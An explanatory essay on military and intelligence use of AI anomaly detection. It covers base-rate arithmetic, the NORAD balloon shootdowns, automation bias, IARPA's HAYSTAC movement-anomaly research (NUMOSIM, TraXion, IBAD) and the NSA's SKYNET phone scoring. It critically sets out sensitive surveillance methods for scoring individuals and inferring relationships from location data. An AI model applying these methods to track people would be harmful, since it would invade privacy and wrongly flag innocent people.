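# Military use of AI anomaly detection and civilian tips for situational awareness

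## Anomaly detection, tips and the arithmetic of rare events

Armed forces and intelligence agencies get information from civilians in two ways. They use software to find unusual patterns in the data that people and vehicles generate in everyday life, such as phone records, ship positions and traces of movement. They also take tips, which are reports that a person or company passes to the authorities. Commanders want both for situational awareness, the military term for knowing who and what is in an area, what they are doing and what they may do next.

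Anomaly detection software learns what is normal in a body of data and flags what departs from it. Stiil (2025), an AI architect at the defence-software company Systematic, gave a talk on its use at sea. The talk starts from the "pattern of life", a record of how people and vessels in an area usually behave, and treats suspicious behaviour as a departure from that record.

Tips are much older than AI anomaly detection. Some come from volunteers, some from people the authorities have asked to keep watch, and some from companies that sell information. During the Battle of Britain, volunteers in the Royal Observer Corps reported the number and height of incoming German aircraft to the air defences. The United States had similar organisations in the Second World War and the Cold War. Small Wars Journal's *Citizen Sensors* (2026) places Ukraine's ePPO, a phone app for reporting drones and missiles,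 in the same tradition.

A cue is an alert from one sensor or data source that directs another to look at a place or object. A ground radar cues a fighter by passing it a track so that the pilot knows where to look. Engineers can measure how often a radar is wrong, but nobody can do that for a stranger who phones in a single tip and who may have a grudge or be repeating what a neighbour said.

### How the software produces an alert

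Suppose the data are the positions of mobile phones in a port city. The operators collect a few months of them and fit a model of what is normal, such as how many phones are in each district at each hour and where each phone usually spends the night. The program scores each new observation by how improbable it is under the model. A phone that crosses the city at 3 a.m. and stops beside the naval base scores higher than one that stays at home overnight. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the program sends an alert for every score above it to a person who decides what to do.

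The score measures how unusual behaviour is, and most unusual behaviour is innocent. The owner of the phone beside the naval base may have just started work as a night cleaner. Other programs score people by how closely they resemble known suspects. Those programs must learn from confirmed cases, which are scarce, and they are poor at finding threats unlike the ones in their training data. Anomaly detection, which the US research programme HAYSTAC applies to human movement, needs no examples of threats, but this means it has no information about what a threat looks like.

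No formula determines where the threshold should be. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) proposes setting it to produce about as many alerts as the operators can handle. In a test on computer-network data, a threshold that the software readjusted every minute produced fewer alerts than a fixed one. This lowered both the detection rate (the share of real threats that a system flags) and the false alarm rate (the share of harmless cases that it flags). Moving a threshold always shifts both rates in the same direction, so operators need a better model or better data to improve one without worsening the other.

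### The base-rate calculation

The value of an alert depends heavily on the base rate, the share of real threats among everything under watch. This rate is independent of the software.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000,000 people in a region are of interest to the military, a base rate of 0.01%. A system with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1% flags 80 of the 100 and misses 20. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 people, or 9,999. Of the 10,079 people flagged, 80 are of interest to the military. This share, called the precision, is about 0.8%, or one in 126.

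An analyst who knows only that the system clears 99% of harmless people may well commit the base-rate fallacy by treating a flag as near-proof. Better detection would hardly help, since catching all 100 would raise precision only to 1.0%. For half of the flags to be correct at the original detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.008%, or about one harmless person in 12,500.

The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about software that looks for intruders in computer networks. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), the data-mining detectors of that time could not get below about one false alarm per thousand harmless events, and most machine-learning detectors two decades later still raised around one per hundred. The 1% in the worked example is therefore not a harsh assumption, at least by that field's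 standards.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a count by Yang and colleagues at a network security operations centre, which received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. True attacks made up 0.01% of them, or roughly two to 13 a day. Another 27% were failed attack attempts. In the largest group, 49%, the detection rule had correctly matched the activity it was designed to detect, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. Anomaly detection applied to civilians' movements is likely to produce many similar alerts, in which the software correctly detects something unusual but the cause is a new job or a sick relative.

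A flag still raises the chance that a given person is of interest from one in 10,000 to one in 126. That is enough to justify looking at the person again, but nowhere near enough to justify arresting or shooting anyone.

### Adding a tip

Suppose someone reports one of the flagged people, and a real threat is 20 times as likely to be reported as a harmless person. Before the tip, the odds that the person was a threat were 80 to 9,999, or about 1 to 125. The tip multiplies those odds by 20, which gives 20 to 125, a probability of about 14%. A second tip of the same quality from an independent source would raise it to about 76%.

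The multiplication is valid only if the tip did not depend on the flag. Suppose police visit everyone the system flags, and neighbours notice the visits and report 40% of the people visited, whether or not they are threats. The table compares this with independent tipsters, who are assumed to report 40% of real threats and 2% of harmless people.

| | Everyone | Flagged | Flagged, plus an independent tip | Flagged, plus a tip that the flag prompted |
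|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of interest | 100 | 80 | 32 | 32 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 | 200 | 4,000 |
| Share of interest | 0.01% | 0.8% | 14% | 0.8% |

In the last column the tip adds no evidence, although the file now holds two entries against the person instead of one. A rumour can cause the same error and be harder to trace. If talk about a man led his neighbour to call, and had already led the agency to lower its threshold for his street, the flag and the tip have a common cause. Most real cases probably lie between independence and full dependence. A tip that is partly independent of the flag might warrant a factor of three instead of 20, which would make the probability a little over 2%.

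Corroboration means checking a flag or tip against a source that did not depend on it. An analyst can rarely calculate how much a tip depends on an alert, but can ask whether the tip arrived before or after the alert became visible and how the tipster knew. Deliberate deception needs a different defence. Small Wars Journal warns that false reports could draw expensive interceptors towards cheap drones or towards nothing. It recommends that an app verify its users' identities or, if it can't, that analysts check reports by other means, such as imagery. Identity checks deter liars but don't help when many honest people report the same story they have all heard.

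### Radar filters and the balloons of February 2023

People who receive too many alerts tend to change whatever produces them. *The Exclusion Ratchet* points out that in network security, triage deals with the alerts a rule produces, whereas narrowing the rule changes it permanently. Radar operators also use filters to reduce alerts, and in February 2023 the joint US-Canadian North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) learned what its filters had been excluding.

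General Glen VanHerck, then its commander, explained the mechanism at a briefing on 12 February, transcribed in the Department of Defense's *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (2023). Radars have "velocity gates", settings that discard returns from slow objects because much of what moves slowly is clutter. Operators can also filter by altitude. In PBS's *U.S. reveals new details about flying objects*, Scott Clancy, a retired Canadian major-general, said that unfiltered data can overwhelm operators, so they remove what does not fit the threats they expect. A balloon drifting at the speed of the wind did not match those threats.

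Four earlier balloons had approached or crossed the United States without anyone detecting them in real time, according to a summary of an earlier briefing in *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command* (Erickson, 2023). The filters may not fully explain this, since Clancy also spoke of gaps in intelligence that VanHerck had since closed.

The fifth balloon was Chinese and about 200 feet tall. On 1 February people in Billings, Montana, photographed a pale disc in the daytime sky, and their pictures made the balloon public. NORAD learned little from them. Its deputy commander told the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on National Defence (*NDDN Committee Meeting*, 2023) that NORAD had already followed the balloon over western Canada on 30 and 31 January, with some gaps in radar coverage. A US fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina on 4 February.

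NORAD then adjusted its radar gates to pick up smaller and slower objects, and new tracks appeared. An official explained, in remarks reported by CNN (2023) on 13 February, that setting a radar to look for something makes finding it more likely. Fighters shot down an object over Alaska on 10 February, a suspected balloon over the Yukon on the 11th and another object over Lake Huron on the 12th. VanHerck believed that NORAD had never before fired on anything in US airspace.

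The Lake Huron object shows that the extra radar sensitivity was of little use without a good way to check what had been detected. On the evening of 11 February, a radar picked up a contact about 70 miles north of the Montana border. F-15 fighters went to investigate but found nothing, because it was getting dark and the area had no data link through which ground radars could cue them. The radar operators then lost the track, and NORAD put it down as an anomaly. Hours later an intermittent contact appeared further east, probably the same object, and the next day fighters reached it and destroyed it with a heat-seeking missile. The pilots could not describe it reliably because they were flying past something very small that was barely moving. People on the ground had almost no chance of noticing this object, though they had stood a fair chance of noticing a balloon 200 feet tall.

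VanHerck had already judged that the object posed no military threat. The case for shooting it down was that nobody could identify it, its path ran near sensitive defence sites, and it was flying at a height where it might endanger airliners. President Biden said afterwards that the three later objects were most likely balloons belonging to private companies, hobbyists or research institutions. By 17 February the US Coast Guard had given up its search in Lake Huron, while about 130 members of the Canadian forces were involved in the search for the Yukon wreckage, in a metre or more of snow.

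If Biden's assessment was right, all three objects shot down after the filters were changed were harmless. The one confirmed surveillance balloon was also the one for which the United States had separate intelligence about its origin, the Pentagon official Melissa Dalton told reporters. This doesn't prove that the old settings were right, since earlier balloons had gone unnoticed. But an organisation that lowers its threshold needs a cheap way to check the additional alerts, and NORAD checked them by sending fighter jets.

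### The person who reads the alert

The arithmetic so far assumes that the person reviewing the alerts judges each one on its merits. In experiments, people have overlooked real threats because the threats were rare, and have also believed a machine when it was wrong.

In laboratory searches, miss rates can climb from about 10% to 30% or 40% when targets become rarer and nothing else changes. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications and found no reliable change in people's ability to tell a target from a non-target. Instead, people became less willing to say that a target was there, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Professional screeners and radiologists showed no reliable difference from novices. The true shift may be smaller, because the less precise studies reported larger effects. The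 shift was also larger when participants were told after every trial whether they had been right, since this feedback usually confirmed that there was no target. Analysts in the field seldom get such prompt feedback, so the laboratory results probably overstate their problem somewhat.

Most of those experiments used targets that appeared 2% to 5% of the time, which is common by military standards. The phone game Airport Scanner, in which players inspect luggage, has produced data on much rarer targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In the worked example above, real threats make up 0.8% of the flags, which is between those two rates. Speed, Wheeler and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing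 Human Performance*, tested a task closer to guard duty. Participants watched videos of alarms along a simulated perimeter, most of them set off by weather, birds and other animals. Their responses drifted towards "no threat", as expected, but the study had only 12 participants and the videos turned out to be too easy.

The low-prevalence effect is hard to reduce. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list remedies that had failed in earlier research, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. They instead scattered known targets through the task, much as airports project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags. This reduced the effect, but mainly for targets that resembled the planted ones. That limit matters for anomaly detection because its main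 attraction is the chance of catching threats that nobody anticipated.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, has the opposite effect. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online played the part of drone operators. Each participant saw a rapid series of images marked as enemy or civilian, had to recall how one of them had been marked, and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and its opinions were random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their judgement in 58% of cases in the laboratory and 67% online, and accuracy fell from 72% to 54% and from 65% to 41% respectively. The task did not resemble a real targeting procedure, and the participants were not soldiers. *People Copy the Actions of Artificial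 Intelligence* reports an experiment in which people were asked to pick out a terrorist from a group. Of those who heard that an AI had chosen person C, 35% made the same choice, while practically nobody did among those who had not heard this.

Deference is much weaker where people can check for themselves. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to classify aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of their wings and tail, then gave them advice from a supposed AI or human analyst that was sometimes wrong. Participants changed 23% of their answers. With AI advice, the probability of a change was 19% among those least familiar with AI, 29% among the moderately familiar and 22% among the most familiar, which suggests that a little knowledge of AI is riskier than none or a lot.

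*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used the same test to compare 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 young, university-educated members of the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, the civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. Overall, the cadets changed their answers at little more than half the civilians' rate, and did so nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively as when it had not. Kahn and colleagues think military education may be part of the reason. Skill may be another, since the cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52%, and people who know the answer need advice less.

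Much of the older evidence is open to a similar doubt. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the bias was weak or absent when experts did something close to their own job. Experts in air defence have nonetheless trusted automated systems both too much and too little. According to Horowitz and Kahn, failures in the automated tracking and identification of Patriot missile batteries, together with an established habit of relying on the automatic settings, contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after rejecting what Kahn and colleagues describe as a correct identification of it as a civilian airliner.

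Which mistake is more likely should depend on how often the alarms are right. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested professional airport screeners with a simulated explosives detector that had a detection rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 7%. The screeners distinguished true alarms from false ones quite well, and the researchers argue that nobody can grow complacent when only 48 of 80 alarms are correct. But when the detector marked a harmless spot in a bag that also held a knife, screeners were about eight percentage points more likely to miss the knife. The researchers expect such misplaced alarms to do more harm at a real checkpoint, where far fewer bags contain forbidden items than the 24% in this experiment.

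## HAYSTAC: learning normal human movement to find the abnormal

HAYSTAC (Hidden Activity Signal and Trajectory Anomaly Characterization) is a US research programme that uses AI to learn what normal human movement looks like and to raise an alert when movement departs from it. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies, runs the programme. IARPA is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), not the armed forces, although VICE introduced HAYSTAC as a project of the Pentagon's intelligence branch. The armed forces might use the results.

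IARPA's *Finding a Needle with HAYSTAC* (2022) explains the reasoning behind the programme. Analysts often cannot observe an event itself but might infer it from the movement around it. For example, people flee a terrorist attack while rescuers move towards it, and a closed bridge sends traffic elsewhere. Existing models could follow a migration or the spread of a disease but were too coarse for anything subtler. Jack Cooper, the first programme manager, gave an empty motorway at rush hour as an example of abnormal movement.

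In May 2023, ODNI's *IARPA Kicks Off New Research Program to Detect Changes in Movement Patterns* (2023) named eight lead contractors, including Leidos, L3Harris and two parts of Raytheon, with 27 universities, non-profits and companies working under them. IARPA's June 2025 fact sheet, *HAYSTAC*, lists only two of the eight, the consultancy Deloitte and the Virginia company Novateur Research Solutions. The sheet gives no reason for the change, but the timing would fit a cut after the 18-month first phase. IARPA has also shortened the last phase from 12 months to eight, for a total of 44 months. Counting from the announcement, the programme would finish around January 2027, so it is probably close to its end. Neither the sheet nor IARPA's programme page reports how well any team has done.

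### A contest in a simulated city

To test a detector, researchers need data with labelled anomalies, and IARPA knew of no such data for the everyday movement of a large population. HAYSTAC's teams therefore simulate a population's daily activity and the location traces it would leave. Some teams then insert activity of their own, and others search the mixed traces for it. The organisers know where the insertions are, so they can score both sides. They repeat the exercise in a series of trials, which should help both sides improve.

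IARPA wants the finished systems to find 80% of anomalous activity, and also to generate activity that is only 10% detectable. Both targets can't be met on the same inserted activity, because detectors that find 80% of it would show that it was not well hidden. How hard each target is to meet also depends on the opposing side, since poorly hidden activity is easy to find and weak detectors are easy to evade. IARPA says it will judge false alarms too, but it sets no target for them in its public documents. When the events are rare, false alarms matter more than either figure, as the earlier worked example showed.

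Research on the generating half of the problem includes *TrajGenAgent* (2026), which describes a system that uses a language model to produce artificial movement. Its developers tested the realism of the generated traces by mixing them with real ones and measuring how well two anomaly detectors could separate them. This is close to IARPA's 10% test and has the same weakness, since a poor detector will fail to pick out even unrealistic traces. One of the two detectors, BeSTAD, later did no better than guessing in another team's tests on simulated data.

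Movement that a detector classifies as normal would be useful to anyone with something to hide, including the intelligence agencies that HAYSTAC serves. Biddle (2026) reports in *Company That Bragged It Could Track U.S. Spies* that the phone-tracking company Anomaly 6 has boasted that it can pinpoint CIA and NSA officials. IARPA's documents do not mention using HAYSTAC to disguise the agencies' own movements, though it seems an obvious use.

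### 200,000 imaginary residents of Los Angeles

*NUMOSIM* (Stanford, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated population that Novateur and the University of California, Los Angeles, have released for anyone to download. The researchers trained a neural network on 180,000 samples from a US household travel survey, then used it to generate a diary for each of 200,000 imaginary residents, with 16 types of activity such as work, school and eating out. They assigned each activity to a real place in Los Angeles and checked the results against published figures for commuting times and daily distances. They then worked out when residents would arrive at each place by simulating their trips on the real road map at the speed limit.

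The result is a list of visits for eight weeks in early 2024. The first four weeks contain only normal behaviour, for training. In the next four, the researchers altered the diaries of a few residents. Some alterations are one-off, such as a visit to a kind of place the resident doesn't normally go. Others recur, as when someone who used to visit a place once a month starts going every weekend, so only the frequency of the visits is unusual.

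One resident whose data was altered normally leaves home just after 7 a.m. and spends the day at an elementary school. In the altered version, the resident leaves at 1:48 a.m., stays at a business called Silver Screen Sight and Sound from 2:28 a.m. until 1:19 p.m., and reaches the school at 2 p.m. The same detour recurs on other days. The labels mark the inserted visit as anomalous, along with the visits before and after it, because their times had to change.

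Only 381 of the 200,000 residents are anomalous, a base rate of 0.19%, or one in 525. That is 19 times the rate of one in 10,000 assumed for people of interest in the earlier worked example. Among visits in the test period, the base rate is 0.02%, or about one in 4,900. The full eight weeks contain 34.3 million visits. If half of them fall in the test period, about 3,500 test visits are anomalous, or about nine for each altered resident.

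Researchers usually score detectors on this data by average precision. The detector ranks everyone from most to least suspicious. For each real anomaly, the researcher calculates what share of the names up to and including that one are real anomalies, then averages those shares. If there are three real anomalies, ranked 1st, 4th and 10th, the shares are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and the average precision is 0.6. A perfect list scores 1, and a list in random order scores about the base rate of anomalies, which here is 0.002 for residents and 0.0002 for visits.

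Stanford and colleagues tried three neural networks designed for bus and taxi routes, and all three scored about as well as chance. A simple statistical test, which only checked whether residents had changed how often they went to each place, scored about 0.016 for both residents and visits. Both scores are low, but the score for visits was nearly 70 times that of the best neural network.

### TraXion: learning to spot a forged visit

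*TraXion* (Hsu, Shahabi and colleagues, 2026) reports far better results on the same data. IARPA funded both *TraXion* and NUMOSIM under the same contract, and Novateur employees worked on both, so the two papers are probably the best public view of what HAYSTAC has produced.

TraXion represents each visit by the person, place, start time, end time and type of activity. It learns in four stages, and the first three run together.

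1. **Corrupted visits.** The program reads a person's visits in runs of 32. It leaves 70% of the runs alone. In the rest it corrupts roughly three visits in ten, by moving the visit to a random place in the city, shifting its time within the gap between its neighbours, or both. It then has to say which visits are false. A false visit may be to an ordinary shop at an ordinary hour, so the program can succeed only by learning which combinations of place, time and activity are plausible for the person.
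2. **A signature for each person.** The program stores a row of numbers for every resident. Training pulls its internal description of each genuine visit towards the signature of the person who made it and away from other people's signatures. The signature also goes in as an input whenever the program judges a visit. A hospital at 3 a.m. can then be normal for a nurse and odd for a schoolteacher.
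3. **Who else was there.** For each visit the program looks up as many as seven visits by other people to the same place, choosing those closest in time. Someone who is in a shop when its usual customers are all at home stands out by this comparison.
4. **Practice on the right kind of anomaly.** The researchers train the program further on artificial anomalies that follow the benchmark's own recipe. For NUMOSIM, this means inserted visits.

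In a smaller simulated population in Berlin, average precision fell by 71% when the researchers left out the training that shapes the signature. The whole process takes at most five days on a single graphics card, so almost any organisation that has the data could run it.

| Average precision on NUMOSIM | Visits | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| Visit-rate test | 0.017 | 0.016 |
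| ICAD, the best earlier method in the comparison | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| TraXion | 0.195 | 0.576 |

ICAD's scores varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.057 for visits and 0.085 for residents. TraXion's lead is real, but this variation makes its size less certain than the averages suggest.

Average precision covers every possible threshold, so an analyst cannot use it to work out how many names on a given list will be right. The paper's F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, is more helpful for that. At the best threshold, TraXion's F1 is 0.65 for residents and 0.29 for visits. If precision and detection rate for residents are equal at that point, which the score alone does not guarantee, the analyst would receive 381 names, about 247 of them anomalous residents and 134 ordinary ones. The list would miss another 134 anomalous residents. A list of the same length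 from ICAD would contain about 87 correct names.

The list of visits would be much worse. Of some 3,500 flagged visits, about 1,000 would be anomalous and 2,500 ordinary. An analyst would often know whom to look at without knowing which of that person's visits were anomalous. This makes sense if an altered resident has about nine anomalous visits, because weak signals from several visits can add up to a strong signal about the person.

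Two correct names out of three is a useful result, and the implied false alarm rate of 0.07% is far below the 1% in the earlier worked example. But even at that rate, only one flag in 11 would be correct if one person in 10,000 were of interest. The researchers also needed the answers to find the best threshold, which an agency would have to guess. NUMOSIM contains anomalies but no threats, so a correct name here means only that somebody altered the person's diary.

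### IBAD: days as mixtures of routines

TraXion looks for unusual visits, while *IBAD* (Azarijoo, Krumm and Shahabi, 2026) looks for unusual days, even if the person went only to familiar places.

The researchers first need templates for ordinary days. They divide each day into time slots, note the activity in each slot, and then apply a technique for finding topics in documents. They treat each day as a document and each timed activity, such as "at work at 10 a.m.", as a word. Applied to a survey of more than 200,000 Americans, the technique produced six templates, including a nine-to-five working day, a student's day, an evening shift and a day at home. Most days are a mixture of these templates. For example, a working day with some shopping in the afternoon might be 70% work, 25% leisure and 5% home.

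A neural network then uses a person's earlier days to predict the mixture for a given date. The anomaly score measures how far the actual day departs from the prediction. For each template, the program multiplies the observed share by the logarithm of the observed share divided by the predicted share, then adds up the results. With the prediction above of 70%, 25% and 5%, a day of 60%, 30% and 10% scores 0.03. If the person stays at home and the mixture is 5%, 15% and 80%, the score is 2.0, and staying at home with flu would cause the same alert. An analyst can see at once which template caused the alert, which is harder with TraXion.

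Azarijoo and colleagues thought NUMOSIM lacked realistic anomalies of behaviour, so they made their own. They replaced a day in a person's record with a day from another person's record or from a different part of the same person's week, such as a Sunday in place of a Tuesday. They did this with NUMOSIM's residents and with GPS records of 70 real people, mostly in Beijing, and compared IBAD with eight other methods.

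The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal day, so random guessing scores 0.5. IBAD scored 0.79 to 0.89 on the simulated residents but only 0.60 to 0.71 on the real people. Days taken from another person were easier to detect than days taken from the same person's week. On the simulated data, a standard method called isolation forest, which doesn't use routine templates, did nearly as well as IBAD.

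### From simulated people to real ones

The drop between Los Angeles and Beijing could have several causes. Azarijoo and colleagues point to the small number of people and the many missing days in the Beijing records. A language model also had to infer what people were doing at each stop, since GPS gives only a position. But an intelligence agency would also have to work with missing data and uncertain activities, whereas NUMOSIM's residents never lose their signal and never leave the Los Angeles area in eight weeks.

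The order of the methods also changed, which is more surprising. TOD4Traj, an older method, scored close to chance on the simulated residents but had the best AUROC on the real people in all three versions of the test. ICAD, the runner-up to TraXion on NUMOSIM, scored between 0.60 and 0.78 on the simulated residents and between 0.48 and 0.57 on the real ones. Some of this is surely noise, since there were only 70 spliced days. Still, it suggests that a contest in a simulated city could produce the wrong winner or eliminate a method that would have worked.

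Simulated people may also be too regular. Simulators are usually judged by totals and averages, such as the number of trips and how long they last, as was the model behind NUMOSIM. *Do simulated agents move like people?* (LaRock, Zhang and Hackl, 2026) compared about 50,000 real journeys in the Paris region with a similar number from a detailed simulation. The two looked alike in aggregate, but the simulated travellers made fewer of the rare long journeys (the longest was 114 km, against 161 km in the real data), used a smaller part of the road network (36% of its junctions, against 45%) and were easier to predict.

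LaRock and colleagues studied routes in a different simulator, whereas NUMOSIM records visits. But if NUMOSIM's simulated people are also too regular, a detector trained on them will treat ordinary variation in real people as abnormal and raise more false alarms in use than it did in testing. The 0.07% above would then be too optimistic, perhaps by a lot. Measuring the difference would require real data in which someone has checked the flags.

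TraXion was trained on anomalies generated the same way as those in the test, but a foreign intelligence officer or a bomb-maker will not provide such examples in advance. Hsu and colleagues ran one test without this help, using real log-in records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a "red team" playing the part of attackers had moved from computer to computer. Average precision for single log-ins was 0.017, about 13 times chance, whereas TraXion's score for single visits on NUMOSIM was nearly 1,000 times chance. On the log-in records, TraXion was also statistically no better than five detectors designed for such logs. Log-ins are not journeys, so the comparison is loose, but this is the closest the paper comes to testing TraXion on real people acting as adversaries.

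Even within simulations, detection performance depends on the kind of anomaly. In simulated versions of Berlin and Atlanta, 120 of 1,000 residents change habits such as how they eat, work and socialize. TraXion's average precision there was 0.41, about three and a half times chance. For NUMOSIM's residents, it was about 300 times chance.

A benchmark's designers decide what counts as an anomaly, but people they haven't labelled as anomalous can also change their routines. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BeSTAD*, tested another IARPA-funded method on 6,000 of NUMOSIM's residents and got an average precision of just under 0.01. They attribute the low figure largely to residents whose routines had changed considerably but who weren't labelled as anomalous. That may be a fair defence of the method as a detector of change, but for an analyst each of those residents would still be a false alarm.

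IARPA also wants models of normal movement that hold across places and populations. Azarijoo and colleagues tried something like this by using the American templates to look for anomalies among people in Beijing. AUROC was 0.63 when the spliced day came from another person. When it came from the same person's week, AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. An agency is most likely to want such a model for countries where it has no household survey, and this result gives little reason to think that an American survey would be an adequate substitute.

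### The privacy argument

IARPA presents HAYSTAC partly as research into privacy. It argues that sensors now record so much movement that someone needs to establish what the records reveal, and that a good model of normal movement would separate anomalous movement from movement that "maintains an expectation of privacy". In a talk that VICE quoted, Cooper said more bluntly, "There's no such thing as living off the grid." VICE took this to be about "privacy, or rather a lack of it", and described what one company had pitched to the programme, including software that tracks people by their typing, mouse movements and gait. That company was not among the eight lead contractors.

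IARPA's argument has some merit. Setting sensible limits on the use of movement traces requires measuring how much they reveal, and simulated residents let researchers study this without following anyone. The NUMOSIM paper gives privacy as one reason for using simulation.

The argument is much weaker when applied to the finished software. To learn what is normal, the software has to process everybody's movements, including those of the people whose expectation of privacy it is supposed to respect. The public examples, such as the empty motorway, concern crowds, which an agency could monitor with anonymous counts, but the published methods score individuals, and TraXion keeps a signature for each one.

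Tying privacy to normality also works against people with unusual lives. Xie and colleagues give the example of a health worker on night shifts, whom a detector might flag because most people do not commute at midnight. They address this by comparing each person's movements with that person's own past. This is fairer to the night worker, but it needs a long record of their movements, so reducing false alarms here requires closer surveillance.

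The same data can also reveal relationships. *CoBAD* (Wen, Cao and Akoglu, 2025) describes a detector that flags unexpected company and unexpected absences, such as a colleague missing from a regular lunch. On simulated data from Tokyo, it scored below 0.02 for single events on a measure close to average precision, so most of its alerts would be false. TraXion is better at working out who knows whom, and it can do this even if no one behaves abnormally. Hsu and colleagues trained it on some of the friendships among real users of a check-in app in Tokyo, then tested whether it could identify others from the places people had visited. In 78% of cases, it ranked the true friend among the top ten of 101 candidates.

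## Scoring people from phone records: SKYNET in Pakistan and Lavender in Gaza

HAYSTAC's researchers work mostly with simulated people. About ten years before that program began, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, was scoring real phones in Pakistan. Its SKYNET program looked for people who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. Lavender, which Israeli journalists described in 2024, reportedly scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

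Both systems mainly score people by how closely they resemble known suspects, so neither is strictly an anomaly detector. Unusual behaviour still affects the score, because analysts associate habits such as frequently changing phones with the people they are looking for.

### Seven couriers and 55 million phones

Most public knowledge of SKYNET comes from two sets of slides that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept (2015) published. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces the main set, dated 5 June 2012. In it, NSA analysts ask whether they can use a handful of couriers' phones to find others that "behave similarly".

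The analysts worked from the call records of Pakistan's major telephone companies. These records show which phones contacted each other, when, and through which mast, so a series of them traces a phone's movements. The analysts included every phone number or SIM card they had seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, about 55 million. The number of people was different, since one person may own three SIM cards and a family may share one.

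The program calculated 80 features for each phone. The second set of slides, which The Intercept published alongside the first, lists behaviour that interested the analysts. This included travelling from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back within a month, making overnight trips and visiting airports. It also included receiving calls but never making them, often switching the phone off, and frequently swapping SIM cards or handsets. The analysts wanted to know, too, whom a traveller called on arrival and whose phones were near the same mast.

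The NSA had only seven couriers' phones to learn from. According to the NSA slides, the analysts left out one phone at a time, fitted the program to the other six, and compared the missing phone's score with those of 100,000 random phones, which they assumed were harmless. Their first program averaged the features of the couriers' phones and measured how far each phone was from that average. To catch half of the couriers, it had to flag 20% of the random phones.

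They then tried a random forest, a method that builds many decision trees and combines their results. Each tree sorts phones by a series of questions, such as how many masts a phone has used. The false alarm rate fell to 0.18%, but only "if we're allowed to miss half of them", according to a slide. To get more examples, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these numbers lowered the false alarm rate to 0.008%, still at a detection rate of 50%.

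### The rates as numbers of people

Among 55 million phones, the program would wrongly flag 99,000 at a false alarm rate of 0.18%, or 4,400 at 0.008%. The slides contain no estimate of how many couriers there were. If couriers had 100 of the phones, the program would find 50 of those. About one flag in 2,000 would then be correct at the higher false alarm rate, and one in 89 at the lower.

In *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, Hosni and Vulpiani (2017) observe that a false alarm rate of 0.008% would be exceptionally good for a spam filter. It is far less impressive if a false alarm can lead to a terrorism accusation or a death.

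The figure of 99,000, which spread widely after the technology site Ars Technica published it in 2016, is a projection. In the slides, the NSA ranked all 55 million phones and looked at the top 500, a much stricter cut than flagging 99,000. The slides do not report that it flagged every phone above a threshold. The NSA already had 21 of those 500 under surveillance, compared with an expected 0.64 if the program had picked phones at random, and the analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track.

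This evidence is weaker than it seems. A phone under surveillance belongs to someone an analyst once suspected, and the people on the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's spy agency and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". The NSA also doesn't say whether any of the 21 had been among the extra training examples. The slides don't show who owned the other 479 phones.

Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, made a more basic objection, quoted in Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016). He said that there were very few known terrorists to learn from, and that if the NSA had tested the program on the same records it trained on, its assessment was worthless. The slides show that the analysts held back each courier in turn, so the objection about testing seems not to apply. The small sample is still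 a problem, because with seven phones, finding or missing one changes the detection rate by 14 percentage points. The phones also may not have been independent. Two of them could have belonged to one man, or to two men who travelled together, and the program would then have trained on a near-copy of the phone that was held back.

The NSA's other measure gives an idea of how uneven the results were. For each courier, the analysts took the reciprocal of the phone's rank (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/10 for tenth), then averaged these scores. With the extra training examples, the average was 1/14. If this average covered all seven phones, it could result from one phone in second place and six far down the list. Without the extra examples, the average was slightly better, at 1/9.9, even though the false alarm rate was more than 20 times higher.

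Hosni and Vulpiani also think the program was at high risk of overfitting, which means learning coincidences in a few examples instead of patterns that hold more widely. Seven men may share a route or a phone company for reasons unrelated to carrying messages.

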